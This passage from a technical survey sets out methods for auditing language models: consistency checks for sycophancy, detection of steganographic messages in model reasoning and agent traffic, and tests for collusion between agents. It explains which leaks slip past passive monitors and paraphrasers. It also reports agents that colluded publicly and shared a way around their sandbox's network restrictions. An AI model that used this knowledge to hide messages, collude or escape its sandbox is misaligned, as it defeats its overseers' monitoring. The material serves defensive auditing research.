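The comparison with a stranger is a good default for a user with no special knowledge, because it allows for the ordinary weight of an opinion. If the user knows more than the stranger, the comparison is unfair to the user, so D should also keep the user's relevant expertise and the comparison should give the stranger the same qualifications.

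Even a well-chosen D leaves some cases to judgement. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound, for example by hiding uncertainty or leaving out a correction. A pair of runs can establish the first two conditions, but somebody has to assess the quality of the reply to establish the third.

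### Who decides that two wordings mean the same

The formula for paraphrase applies only to questions with the same content, and a tester can sometimes use logic to check whether two questions meet that condition. Huang and Zhang asked models whether an action was wrong and, in separate runs, whether it was acceptable. If the two words are exact opposites, a consistent model answers yes to exactly one of the questions, so the shares of yes answers should add up to 100%. A model that calls 40% of actions wrong and 45% acceptable is 15 points short, so it has some tendency to answer no regardless of the question.

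Without pushback, every model was within 6.6 points of 100%. Pushback shifted the balance towards "no" by up to 26 points, so in a test with only one of the two questions, part of this shift would look like a change of moral judgement. The pair of questions is still open to dispute, since some people would call an action regrettable without calling it either wrong or fully acceptable.

Freer rewordings are harder to judge. A teacher could answer yes to "Is this essay good enough to hand in?" and no to "Is this essay ready to hand in?" because the title page is missing, even though the questions look equivalent. A language model used as the judge may overlook the same distinction as the model under test. It may also explain away a difference once it has seen the two answers. It is therefore safer to have human reviewers approve the pairs before anyone runs the model, and to record where the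 reviewers disagree.

### Small differences along a chain

Small changes in wording can also add up to a change in meaning. "Good enough to hand in" can become "ready to hand in", then "finished", then "as good as you can make it". Each step seems to keep the meaning, but the first and last questions deserve different answers.

The same happens when a tester allows a small difference ε between the probabilities of a yes. If each of n steps stays within ε, the first and last probabilities can differ by as much as nε. With a tolerance of 0.05 and ten steps, the assistant could approve an essay 80% of the time under the first wording and 30% under the last, even though every neighbouring pair passes.

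The tester can prevent this by comparing every wording with one fixed original. If the probability for each wording is within ε of the original's, no two probabilities differ by more than 2ε. Alternatively, the tester can estimate the probability for every wording and compare the highest with the lowest.

A long chain can also help to locate a problem. Suppose a deterministic assistant answers yes to the first of 17 wordings and no to the last. Two neighbouring wordings must then get different answers. To find such a pair, the tester runs the middle wording, keeps the half whose ends get different answers, and repeats. This takes four runs beyond the first two, and a person then only has to judge whether the two wordings mean the same thing.

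### Checks that need three or more runs

Some inconsistencies appear only when we combine the answers to several related questions. Suppose we ask a forecaster for three probabilities in separate runs:

- A bill passes this year: 0.6.
- The court strikes it down, if it passes: 0.5.
- The bill passes and the court strikes it down: 0.4.

The third number should be the product of the first two, 0.3. Any two of the answers could belong to a consistent forecaster, so a violation needs three runs. With p for the stated probability, the requirement is:

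`∀π. ∀π′. ∀π″. (π asks about A, π′ about B given A, π″ about A and B) → p_π″ = p_π · p_π′`

Inconsistent probabilities can cost money. Suppose the forecaster buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, at prices equal to its probabilities. A trader buys half a ticket on the bill passing for 30 cents. If the bill passes, the trader receives 50 cents and spends it on a ticket for the court striking the bill down, at the price already agreed. The trader has paid 30 cents to receive $1 only if both events happen. The forecaster will pay 40 cents for a ticket with that same payout, so the trader can sell it one and make 10 cents whatever happens.

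Such checks are attractive for forecasts because testers don't have to wait for the events. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies them to language models, using yes-or-no questions that a language model drafts from news articles. Each question has a set period after which anyone can verify the answer. The Bayesian baseline of Atwell and colleagues is a similar check with four answers: the initial probability, the two probabilities of the evidence and the final probability.

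A tester has to allow for variation here too. If the first two answers above can each vary by 0.05 between runs, their product can range from about 0.25 to 0.36. A stated 0.35 would then be within normal variation, but 0.4 would still be suspicious.

### Training for consistency

One way to train a model on pairs of runs is to reuse its own answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) record a model's answer to a plain question. They then add a line in which the user prefers a wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer to the longer prompt. Their second method instead trains the model to have similar activations on the final part that the two prompts share.

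A preliminary experiment suggested that the second method could work. When Irpan and colleagues overwrote a small model's activations on the longer prompt with those from the plain question, the model resisted the user's suggestion in 86% of cases, up from 49%. In the main experiments, on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Training on the words did not lower accuracy on plain questions, and raised it slightly for two of the larger models. Training on answers from an older, weaker model generally gave worse results, which is a reason to use the model's own current answers.

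Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training teaches no new good behaviour. It trains the model to repeat its answer to the plain question, so if that answer is wrong, the model learns to give it to every user. Disagreement between two wordings reveals errors, because at least one of two different answers to a factual question must be wrong. If 20% of questions get different answers in two wordings, the error rate averaged over both wordings is at least 10%. Agreement doesn't show that the answers are right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

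Consistency training can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often users' suggestions are right. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 plain questions correctly and adopts a user's suggestion half the time. It gets 35 right if users always suggest a wrong answer and 85 if they always suggest the right one. Perfect consistency training would bring both figures to 70, which helps misinformed users but harms well-informed ones. If users are right more than 70% of the time, the training lowers overall accuracy. Irpan and colleagues measured resistance to wrong suggestions and accuracy without any suggestion, so we can't tell from their results how the trained models treat a user who is right.

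## Detecting hidden messages by comparing runs

To test for sycophancy, we can change the user's stated opinion and compare the model's answers. Hidden messages are harder to test for, because the text looks ordinary to everyone except its intended reader, and the auditor may never see the secret input. An auditor can compare the text with text that has no hidden message, compare what two readers gain from it, or run the sender again with a different secret.

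### Hidden messages and innocent text

Gustavus Simmons posed the problem in 1983 with a story about two prisoners. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they write and will stop them at the first sign of a hidden message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations of a text. Innocent texts follow a distribution P_C, and texts with something hidden in them follow a distribution P_S. The difference between them is the relative entropy, summed over all possible texts t:

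`D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(t) · log₂ [P_C(t) / P_S(t)]`

A method of hiding messages is ε-secure if this number is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, meaning the two distributions are identical. If the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, the probability of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−ε). With ε = 0.1, such a warden misses at least 93% of hidden messages. If Alice hides something in each of 100 independent texts, the lower bound on the probability that the warden misses all of them drops to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so a small difference can become detectable over a long correspondence.

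Cachin's warden has unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) introduced a definition of security for wardens with limited computing time. The 2009 journal version models innocent communication as a distribution over whole sequences of messages, since what Alice would normally write depends on what she has written before. The warden can draw samples of innocent text after any history, knows the hiding method and chooses the messages to be hidden. The method is secure if no efficient warden does noticeably better than guessing at telling whether a text hides a message. Cryptographers have proved that hidden messages can meet such definitions, so an auditor cannot rely on inspecting the text alone.

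Both definitions compare distributions under two conditions, as we did for models that answer at random. Equal distributions meant in that case that the model met the requirement, but here they mean that the warden cannot detect the hidden message.

### The missing reference

A warden who does not know what innocent text looks like cannot apply either definition. Cachin assumes that everyone knows the distributions, and warns that the results depend on how well the model fits real data. If innocent messages were strings of random bits, for example, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure, but no real warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

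Nobody has such a reference for the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting one would be circular, because we would first have to know which samples contain nothing hidden. Samples from another model may not help, since normal reasoning varies with the model and its training. OpenAI's o3, for instance, sometimes uses words so strangely in its reasoning that researchers cannot tell whether the words encode anything. Asking another model to flag suspicious text is also unreliable, because text with hidden content can look normal and odd text can be a harmless by-product of training.

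### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues therefore examine what readers can do with a text. If a message contains something that only its intended receiver can decode, it should help the receiver more than it helps other readers of similar ability. The auditor chooses a task with known answers and gives it to the receiver and to a trusted stand-in, which Anwar and colleagues call a sentinel. Each of them attempts the task with and without the message, which makes four conditions:

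| Reader | Accuracy without the message | Accuracy with the message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Stand-in | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

Let U be a reader's best achievable score on the task and z the message. The gain I and the steganographic gap Δ are:

`I = U(with z) − U(without z)`

`Δ = I_receiver − I_stand-in`

In the example, the gap is 30 − 10 = 20 points. Dividing it by the receiver's gain from the message gives the normalised gap, 20/30 or two thirds, which is the share of that gain that was unavailable to the stand-in.

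Testing both readers without the message accounts for differences in what they already know. Suppose the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 70% to 80% and the stand-in's from 50% to 60%. With the message, the receiver is 20 points more accurate than the stand-in, but both gained 10 points, so the gap between their gains is zero.

This comparison holds the message fixed and changes its reader, so the auditor needs neither a sample of innocent text nor the sender's secret. But the auditor must be able to intercept the message and give it to both readers, the readers must be able to respond without causing real harm, and any effect must show up during the test. The auditor can only estimate the gap from samples. With 1,000 independent answers in each of the four conditions, the 20-point gap in our example has a margin of error of about 6 points at 95% confidence.

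### What the experiments found

Current models hide little on their own, so Anwar and colleagues added the hidden content themselves. In most tests, the same model was both sender and receiver, because a model that writes out its reasoning is in effect sending messages to itself.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote reasoning for school mathematics, harder multiple-choice questions and a coin-tracking puzzle. The same model then acted as the receiver, which saw the original text, and as the stand-in, which saw a version with a varying share of the words enciphered. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words enciphered to 1 with all of them enciphered. When the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B was the stand-in, the gap was negative for lightly enciphered text, because the weaker model had more to gain from reading the larger model's reasoning.

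Next, they trained small models to solve the coin puzzle with private code words, using two codes of different sizes. The table shows what happened when they paired these models with each other and with a model that had learned no code.

| Receiver | Stand-in | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Larger code | No code | 0.92 |
| Larger code | Smaller code | 0.29 |
| Smaller code | No code | 0.70 |
| No code | No code | 0.01 |

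In both the second and third rows, the stand-in lacks two of the receiver's code words, yet the gaps are very different. An auditor therefore has to measure how much a stand-in understands rather than infer it from what the stand-in was taught. Stand-ins can also work out a code for themselves. When Anwar and colleagues made stand-ins reason longer about the text, the stand-ins recovered the code words more often and the gap shrank.

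The gap also depends on the auditing task. In another test, the cipher changed words but left numbers alone. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the mathematics problem, because the numbers were enough to answer it. When the task was to detect whether the text mentioned being evaluated, the gap rose sharply as the cipher changed more of the words.

One experiment shows how the gap differs from our steganography formula, which forbids messages from depending on private state. A model summarised loan applications and then decided them from its own summaries. In the training data, the right decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries were not allowed to mention, and the model learned to write more favourably about one nationality than the other. Such a summary violates our formula, because changing only the nationality changes the text. The gap was not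 positive, however, because the summaries improved an untrained stand-in's accuracy about twice as much as the trained model's. Both predicted the decision with about 88% accuracy from the summary, since anyone can recognise a favourable tone, but the stand-in was less accurate without it. An operator who wants to prevent discrimination therefore needs the formula, because the gap only measures whether reviewers can read everything the model reads.

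### Paraphrasing as a test

Anthropic has used a different test for hidden reasoning, including in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6. A second model paraphrases the reasoning of the model under study. Researchers then train one copy of the underlying base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If paraphrasing removed useful hidden information, the copy trained on the paraphrases should perform worse.

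Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing removes hidden content. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write and read loan summaries that each contained one of six planted signals. Two signals were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the summary's claims. A mild and an aggressive paraphraser then rewrote 1,000 summaries for each signal. The table shows how often the trained reader still made the decision the signal indicated. Guessing would give 50%.

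| Location of the signal | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Claims | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

The mild paraphraser completely removed only one of the six signals. Neither paraphraser had much effect on the signals in the claims. A faithful paraphrase cannot remove such a signal because it has to keep the meaning.

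The aggressive paraphraser also damaged 16% of the summaries. In one, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, and in another, it changed twelve years to "a decade and a half". Even on summaries with no hidden message, a reader's accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%, probably because the vaguer wording obscured the applicants' financial problems.

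Either result of the paraphrase test is therefore ambiguous. If the two trained copies do equally well, there may have been no hidden content, or it may have survived the paraphrasing. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser may have removed hidden content or ordinary information. However, these signals were artificially clean, and a paraphraser might more easily destroy a signal that a model had developed by itself.

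The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals, ranging from 27 to 52 points, though one of the largest gaps was partly an error. The stand-in was only 48% accurate on summaries in an unfamiliar style. When it rewrote them in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, which cut the gap from 52 points to 35. An auditor can overestimate the gap by not getting the stand-in to perform as well as it can.

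### What the gap can miss

The gap can be positive even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a message is a noisy measurement of a quantity that is either 0 or 1. A receiver that uses the right threshold answers correctly 69% of the time, while a stand-in that always answers "1" is correct half the time. This 19-point gap exists only because the stand-in cannot interpret an ordinary measurement. If the gap persists with several capable stand-ins, such an inability is a less likely explanation.

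The gap can also be zero when something is hidden. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, a message can contain hidden content that produces no gap on any of them but a gap of 50 points on some other task. Such content must be useless for every task on the list, so adding tasks never makes hidden content harder to detect. A hidden identifier that marks the text's origin, for example, produces no gap unless one of the tasks is to recover it.

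A second theorem covers hidden content that becomes useful only when the receiver learns some further fact after deployment. If the auditor leaves that fact out of the test, the gap is zero, however many runs the test includes. An auditor would struggle to reproduce everything that an agent with web access might later learn. A receiver could also do badly on purpose, but it would have to match the stand-in's gain without knowing which stand-in the auditor had chosen.

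Anwar and colleagues show that their measure agrees with the classical one in a special case. Suppose half the texts contain a hidden message, the task is to tell whether a given text does, and the receiver always knows. The stand-in's best accuracy is then ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between texts with and without hidden messages. This is the limit on single-transcript monitors derived earlier. Over guessing, the receiver gains ½ and the stand-in gains ½TV, so the normalised gap is 1 − TV, which equals 1 when the classical warden can do no better than guess.

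### What a passive monitor cannot determine

Many operators cannot test the receiver. For example, an assistant on a user's device may read private records and send requests to an agent that another company runs in the cloud. A passive monitor between them can observe the messages and perhaps the cloud agent's actions, but not the record the assistant read before sending each message.

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, study such a monitor when it has the reference that is missing for model reasoning. The monitor is given how often each private state occurs, how an honest sender behaves and the exact distribution of the messages. Even so, it may be unable to determine whether the sender leaks anything.

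In the paper's example, an agent reads an incident report and sends it to one of 16 teams. The report also contains a private bit, equally often 0 or 1, that the teams do not need. Each message has two fields, the team and a 0 or 1. One agent sets the second field by coin toss, and another copies the private bit into it.

| | Coin toss | Private bit |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents sent to the right team | 100% | 100% |
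| Messages with a 1 in the second field | 50% | 50% |
| Information about the whole private state | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Information about the private bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Both senders are exactly equally likely to produce any given message. The cloud agent's actions don't help the monitor, because they depend only on the messages. Knowing the right team for each incident doesn't help either.

The general result uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another on average. Let μ be the distribution of private states and β the distribution of messages. If these are all that the monitor knows, the possible values of the leakage are exactly the interval:

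`[0, G(μ, β)]`

Here G is the largest mutual information that any pairing of states with messages can have while keeping both distributions unchanged. The proof has four steps:

1. Write the sender's behaviour as a table with a row for each private state and a column for each message, where each cell is the probability of that combination. The row totals are μ and the column totals are β.
2. Every table with these totals describes a possible sender, and the monitor cannot distinguish between them.
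3. In one such table, states and messages are independent, so the leakage is zero. In another, it is G.
4. Mixing these two tables in different proportions keeps the totals the same and changes the leakage continuously, so every value in between is possible.

Suppose a private fact is true of half the users, and a sender uses each of two possible messages half the time. The leakage could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. If the sender instead uses one message two thirds of the time, the maximum falls to 0.459 bits, because the messages can no longer match the fact perfectly. The minimum is still 0.

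The interval shrinks to a single value only if there is just one possible private state or one possible message. A stronger monitor might also be given the part of each private state that the task needs, such as the right team, and the exact distribution of messages for each team. This information would determine the leakage only if, for every team, either the rest of the private state or the honest message is always the same.

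A monitor can detect more by watching several messages. If the second field should be a fresh coin toss but has the same value ten times in a row, the monitor has good reason for suspicion. To avoid detection, a sender must therefore reproduce the distribution of the whole sequence, and the interval then applies to whole sequences. A sender that must write each message before it sees later private states may be unable to reach the top of the interval.

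An experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B in 8,192 rounds of a similar routing task. One sender changed the distribution of messages slightly. General-purpose monitors detected it no better than chance, but a monitor that knew how the sender worked had an AUROC of 0.645 from one message and 0.972 from sixteen. A second sender, designed to leave the distribution unchanged, revealed the private bit in 97.7% of rounds. The same informed monitor had an AUROC of only 0.540 against it from sixteen messages. A control monitor that knew the true private bits and how to read the signal detected both senders perfectly from sixteen messages.

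### Replay supplies the missing pairing

The control monitor succeeded because it could match each message with the private state behind it. An auditor can get the same information by replay, because the auditor chooses the private state for each replay and so knows which state is behind each message.

An auditor who considers the two routing senders equally likely beforehand can identify the right one 75% of the time from a single pair. If the second field differs from the private bit, the sender must be tossing a coin. If it matches, copying is the better guess. The coin-tossing sender matches in all of n independent pairs with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the auditor is right with probability 1 − 2^(−(n+1)). This is 99.95% for ten pairs, whereas no number of unpaired messages would improve on 50%.

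This is cheap because the auditor knows which field to check. By contrast, detecting a 5-point difference in how often some chosen feature appears, across all 64 incident reports in the experiment, takes 14,000 runs per report, or 896,000 in total. At a tenth of a cent per run, that would cost about $900. Comparing the complete distribution of free text is a closeness-testing problem and needs far too many runs. The number of private states can also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and a message might depend on a combination without depending on any one fact alone.

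Replay also requires access to the sender actually in use. If someone has tampered with the software on the user's device, running a clean copy elsewhere will not reveal the tampering. The operator could instead keep a trusted log that pairs real messages with real private records, but that log would be a privacy risk. Invented records avoid that risk, but they work only if the sender does not detect that they are a test.

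Even perfectly paired runs can fail to reveal a hidden message if the sender and receiver share a secret key. The messages may be independent of the private state when averaged over keys, but still reveal it to a receiver who has the right key. If the auditor can keep the key fixed while changing the private state, it can detect the dependence.

### A canonical message format

An operator can also limit what a message can carry. Daksh Pandey and colleagues place a trusted program between the two agents. It reads each message, extracts the team, and sends on one fixed string for that team, or the string "REJECT" if it finds no valid team. This removes every other difference in wording or layout. The receiver's decisions stay the same because it already used only the team.

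In our formulas, a canonical format deletes everything outside the projection α before the message reaches the receiver. *Local Allow, Global Deny* instead proposed restricting the sender's input by having a copy of the agent write each message from the permitted view alone.

With K possible strings, a message can carry at most log₂ K bits, or about 4.1 bits for the 17 strings here. A much tighter bound applies to a private fact that is true for half the incidents belonging to each team. If the sender names the wrong team in a fraction ε of messages, then:

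`information about the private fact ≤ 2ε bits per message`

If every message names the right team, the incident determines the message, so a reader can only guess the private fact and will be right half the time. Only messages that name the wrong team could help the reader do better, and they make up a fraction ε of the total. No reader can therefore be right more than 50% + ε of the time, even with a key shared with the sender.

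Without the canonical format, the sender that changed the distribution of messages revealed the private bit in all 8,192 rounds of the experiment. It named the wrong team in 115 rounds (1.4%), so the canonical format limited the leak to 0.028 bits per message, and no reader could guess the bit correctly more than 51.4% of the time. With the format, the reader that had been right every time was right in 49.95% of rounds.

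This bound applies to a single message. If ten messages concern the same private fact, the chance that at least one names the wrong team is at most 10ε, so a reader could be right up to 64% of the time. After 36 messages, the same argument gives no protection. The operator also has to measure the error rate by checking some messages against the right answer. The format fixes only what a message contains, so a sender might still reveal something through the message's timing. The method is unsuitable for agents that negotiate or explain things to each other, because they need free text.

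### What an audit can certify

A match between an agent's messages and the authorised distribution certifies that the messages look as they should. It doesn't certify that they keep private information private. For that, an auditor needs replays with changed private states or a restricted format. If the auditor can also test the receiver, the steganographic gap provides separate evidence, and the two tests together help to explain what is happening:

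| | Positive gap | No positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Message changes with the private state | The receiver probably reads something that the stand-in cannot | Anyone can read the dependence, as in the loan summaries, or the auditing tasks miss it |
| No change found | The stand-in may be too weak, the content may concern something else, or sender and receiver may share a key | Nothing found for these private states, tasks and numbers of runs |

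The bottom right cell is the result an operator hopes for, and it is easy to overstate. After 14,000 replays for each of two private states, an auditor can report that a 5-point difference in a named feature would have raised an alarm with at least 95% probability. The auditor can't conclude that the agent sends no hidden messages, because that claim covers every feature, private state and receiver.

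## Detecting collusion between agents

Hidden messages matter largely because some of the agents in a system could use them to collude, or coordinate against the goal that the operator set for all of them. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* uses the term "secret collusion" only for agents that use steganography to conceal what they are really doing. An auditor can look for secret collusion with the tests for hidden messages.

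Some agents coordinate in the open. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that described themselves as OpenAI models began posting on a little-used German wiki. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts in six weeks. The agents shared answers to timed research questions and a way around their sandbox's network restrictions. Because the posts were public, an auditor could detect the coordination from a single joint log. When messages are private or look innocent, an auditor has to start from what the agents do.

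### What a coalition costs the team

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion by the harm it does to the joint goal. They give a team of language-model agents a score F that all of them are supposed to maximise. In one of their three environments, the agents are engineers who divide up software tickets. They discuss the tickets for several rounds, and then each picks at most one. The score rises with the number and priority of the tickets they take and falls with the effort required and with duplicate picks. A group S of two or more agents is collusive to degree Δ if:

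`F(x*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ`

Here x* is the set of choices the team normally makes, x_S is what the coalition chooses and x_rest is a baseline for everyone else. Suppose four agents normally reach a score of 40. If two of them, A and B, arrange to take the lightest tickets and the score falls to 34, the loss is 6.

To see who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more that agent could have scored by changing only its own choice. Suppose A and B form a coalition, and the regrets are 0 for A, 1 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D. The coalition averages 0.5 and the others average 3.5, so the coalition advantage is the difference, 3. Because the score is a known formula, software can calculate what each agent would have scored with other choices without running the agents again.

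Neither number is proof of coordination, because two agents can cause the same loss by misunderstanding the task or gain the same advantage by chance. A coalition can also benefit without any loss to the team. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to serve themselves while leaving the joint score unchanged. When the coalition included the agent in charge of supplies, the team's overall regret stayed at the level of an honest team, but the coalition usually gained an advantage. An auditor who measured only the joint loss would have missed that advantage.

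### Adding a private channel

The main experiment in *COLOSSEUM* compares three conditions across 19 models. In the control, all agents share one public channel. In the second condition, two randomly chosen agents also get a private channel, but the prompts are unchanged and don't hint that they should collude. In the third, these two agents also receive an instruction to maximise their combined reward. GPT-5.4 rates the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

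| Change from the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence that the private channel increases it. If the channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in 11 or more models about a third of the time. Averaged over all models, the channel raised the judge's rating of what the agents wrote by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents did.

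Even the messages are open to interpretation. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of unprompted collusion in which an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, but this could also be seen as ordinary teamwork. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with those of human readers, with rank correlations from 0.37 to 0.67 depending on the question.

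A follow-up on GPT-4.1-mini expanded the test from 10 random seeds to 50 and found a gain in coalition advantage of 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). Nakamura and colleagues call this estimate exploratory. It probably overstates the effect, because they picked the model for its high first result.

Reading the channel works well when agents write their plans down. In another test, a second model read the private messages of agents instructed to collude and posted any plan it found on the public channel. The coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

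### Shuffling identities

If nobody can read the messages, an auditor can test whether the agents' actions are linked across many runs. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) as a method that combines several tests of behaviour. Such tests often use permutation tests, which compare the real data with copies shuffled to break any link between particular agents.

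Suppose five agents bid for a contract in each of six runs, and two of the five withdraw in each run. A and B are the two that withdraw in three of the runs, and neither withdraws in the other three. If names made no difference, all ten possible pairs would be equally likely to withdraw. We can estimate how often A and B would then withdraw together in at least three runs by shuffling the names within each run many times. This case is small enough to calculate the exact probability, which is about 1.6%.

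That figure is right only if we suspected A and B before looking at the data. The chance that *some* pair withdraws together in at least three runs is about 16%, which is too high to justify accusing anyone.

Shuffling the names would also flag two agents that are each cautious for their own reasons. To allow for this, we can keep the number of times each agent withdraws and shuffle only the runs in which B does so. Three withdrawals can fall among six runs in 20 ways, and just one of these matches A's exactly, so the probability is 5%. Each method of shuffling leaves a different innocent explanation open:

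| What we shuffle | What stays the same | What can still look like coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Names within each run | The conditions of each run | Two agents that both withdraw often |
| The runs in which B withdraws | How often each agent withdraws | Conditions that make both withdraw in the same run |

### A false positive in a real log

Murtuza tried a permutation test on the log of the German wiki. The test paired edits to the same page that were less than 24 hours apart, counted the pairs by two different agents, and compared this count with the counts after shuffling the agents' names. The first version found coordination with a p-value of about 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

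The result was an error because the software had already discarded every pair by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. The unshuffled count was therefore the highest possible, and shuffling could only lower it. This version would have reported coordination in almost any log.

The corrected test kept all the pairs but left out the busiest pages and the least active agents. Of 27,162 pairs, 88.6% came from different agents, a significantly smaller share than after shuffling. The main pattern was agents making several edits in a row to pages they were already working on.

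Yet the agents on this wiki were coordinating. Murtuza found words typical of relayed messages, such as "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", in 4,320 revisions (31.6% of those analysed). The test missed this because its statistic measured when agents edited a page, not what they wrote. A permutation test can detect only the kind of link that its statistic measures, so a negative result does not rule out collusion.

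### Copies that act alike

The most important innocent explanation for matching actions is that many agents are copies of one model. Two copies that read the same news about rising costs will probably raise their prices on the same day without communicating. A test that compares the real runs with shuffled ones would flag them, because their actions match far more often than chance. Most of the teams in *COLOSSEUM* consist of such copies.

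Agents can show joint patterns even when they cannot see each other. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know the size of the group or anyone else's guess, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The study removes the variation caused by the shared target, then compares the guesses with shuffled ones. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), even groups with no extra instructions, linked only by the shared feedback, showed strong joint structure over time but little alignment between agents.

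The best control is to replay the runs with the channel cut and every other input unchanged. Suppose two pricing agents raise their prices together in 80% of runs with the channel and in 70% without it. The model's habits and the shared news are the same in both conditions, so only the 10-point difference is evidence of coordination through the channel. By the sampling bound for a yes-or-no outcome, an auditor needs about 1,500 runs in each condition to detect a difference of that size reliably.

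Rose and colleagues build this idea into their full definition of collusion, which requires that the agents would stop their harmful actions if they could no longer communicate. Because an auditor often cannot rerun the system without communication, they replace this requirement with a correlation. They could run the no-communication test on their own benchmark but leave it for later work. Under the weaker definition, two copies that chat about something harmless and act alike for other reasons could count as colluding.

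The control in *COLOSSEUM* is a partial version of the cut. It removes the private channel but leaves the public one, so it measures the effect of privacy rather than of communication itself. Nakamura and colleagues also point out that the private channel gives the two agents more room to talk. An extra channel of the same size that everyone can read would separate the effect of privacy from the effect of the extra room.

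Cutting the channel works only if the auditor knows about it. The operator of the agents on the German wiki had blocked writing to the open internet, but the agents found a way around this. Some agents may also be able to collude without a channel. Murtuza cites a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which independent pricing algorithms learned collusive strategies without any explicit means of communication. Such algorithms would behave the same with the channel cut, so this control would miss their collusion even though customers would still overpay. The definition of Rose and colleagues might still cover them, because it counts observing another agent's past actions as communication. An operator who cares mainly about the harm should also measure the loss to the joint goal.

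### What the agents know together

Receiving a plan may not be enough for an agent to act on it. If A loses money by raising its price alone, A may wait until the plan is common knowledge, so that each agent knows that the other knows, and so on. Expressing this takes second-order hyperproperties, which quantify over *sets* of runs as well as single runs. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties*, define common knowledge of a fact φ in this way, which for two agents gives:

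`∀π. φ_π → ∃X. π ∈ X ∧ (∀π₁ ∈ X. ∀π₂. (π₁ ~₁ π₂ ∨ π₁ ~₂ π₂) → π₂ ∈ X) ∧ (∀π′ ∈ X. φ_π′)`

`π₁ ~₁ π₂` means that agent 1 cannot tell runs π₁ and π₂ apart, and `~₂` means the same for agent 2. For every run in which φ is true, there must be a set X that contains that run and every run that either agent could confuse with a member of X, and φ must be true in every run in X.

We can adapt one of their examples to a secret plan. A keeps sending the plan to B and stops on some day, and the plan arrives one or two days later. A never learns which, and B never learns when A stopped. Suppose A stops on Monday and the plan arrives on Tuesday. As far as A knows, it might have arrived on Wednesday. If it had, then as far as B knew, A might have stopped on Tuesday. If A had stopped on Tuesday, then as far as A knew, the plan might have arrived on Thursday, and so on, until we reach a run in which nothing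 has arrived by the end of the week. All these runs belong to X, so the plan's arrival is not common knowledge, even though it arrived on Tuesday.

When a monitor observes at most a fixed number b of runs side by side, the set X has at most b members. Beutner and colleagues therefore replace "there is a set X" with b ordinary quantifiers over runs, and existing methods for HyperLTL can check the resulting formula.

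When runs arrive one after another without limit, no program can determine for every formula whether monitoring could ever give a verdict. Beutner and colleagues therefore concentrate on formulas for which new runs cannot overturn a verdict. For common knowledge, their tool MoSo repeats these steps:

1. Add the new run to the log.
2. Take a run in which φ is true and put it in X.
3. Add every run in the log that either agent could confuse with a member of X, and repeat until there is nothing to add.
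4. Report a violation if φ is false anywhere in X. Otherwise, wait for the next run.

Building X in this way avoids testing all 2ⁿ subsets of n runs. MoSo also keeps its earlier results, so it can extend each X instead of starting again. On the sender-and-receiver example, its running time still grew quickly:

| Steps per run | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0.5 s |
| 40 | 75 | 6.0 s |
| 60 | 115 | 48.8 s |
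| 80 | 155 | 230.7 s |

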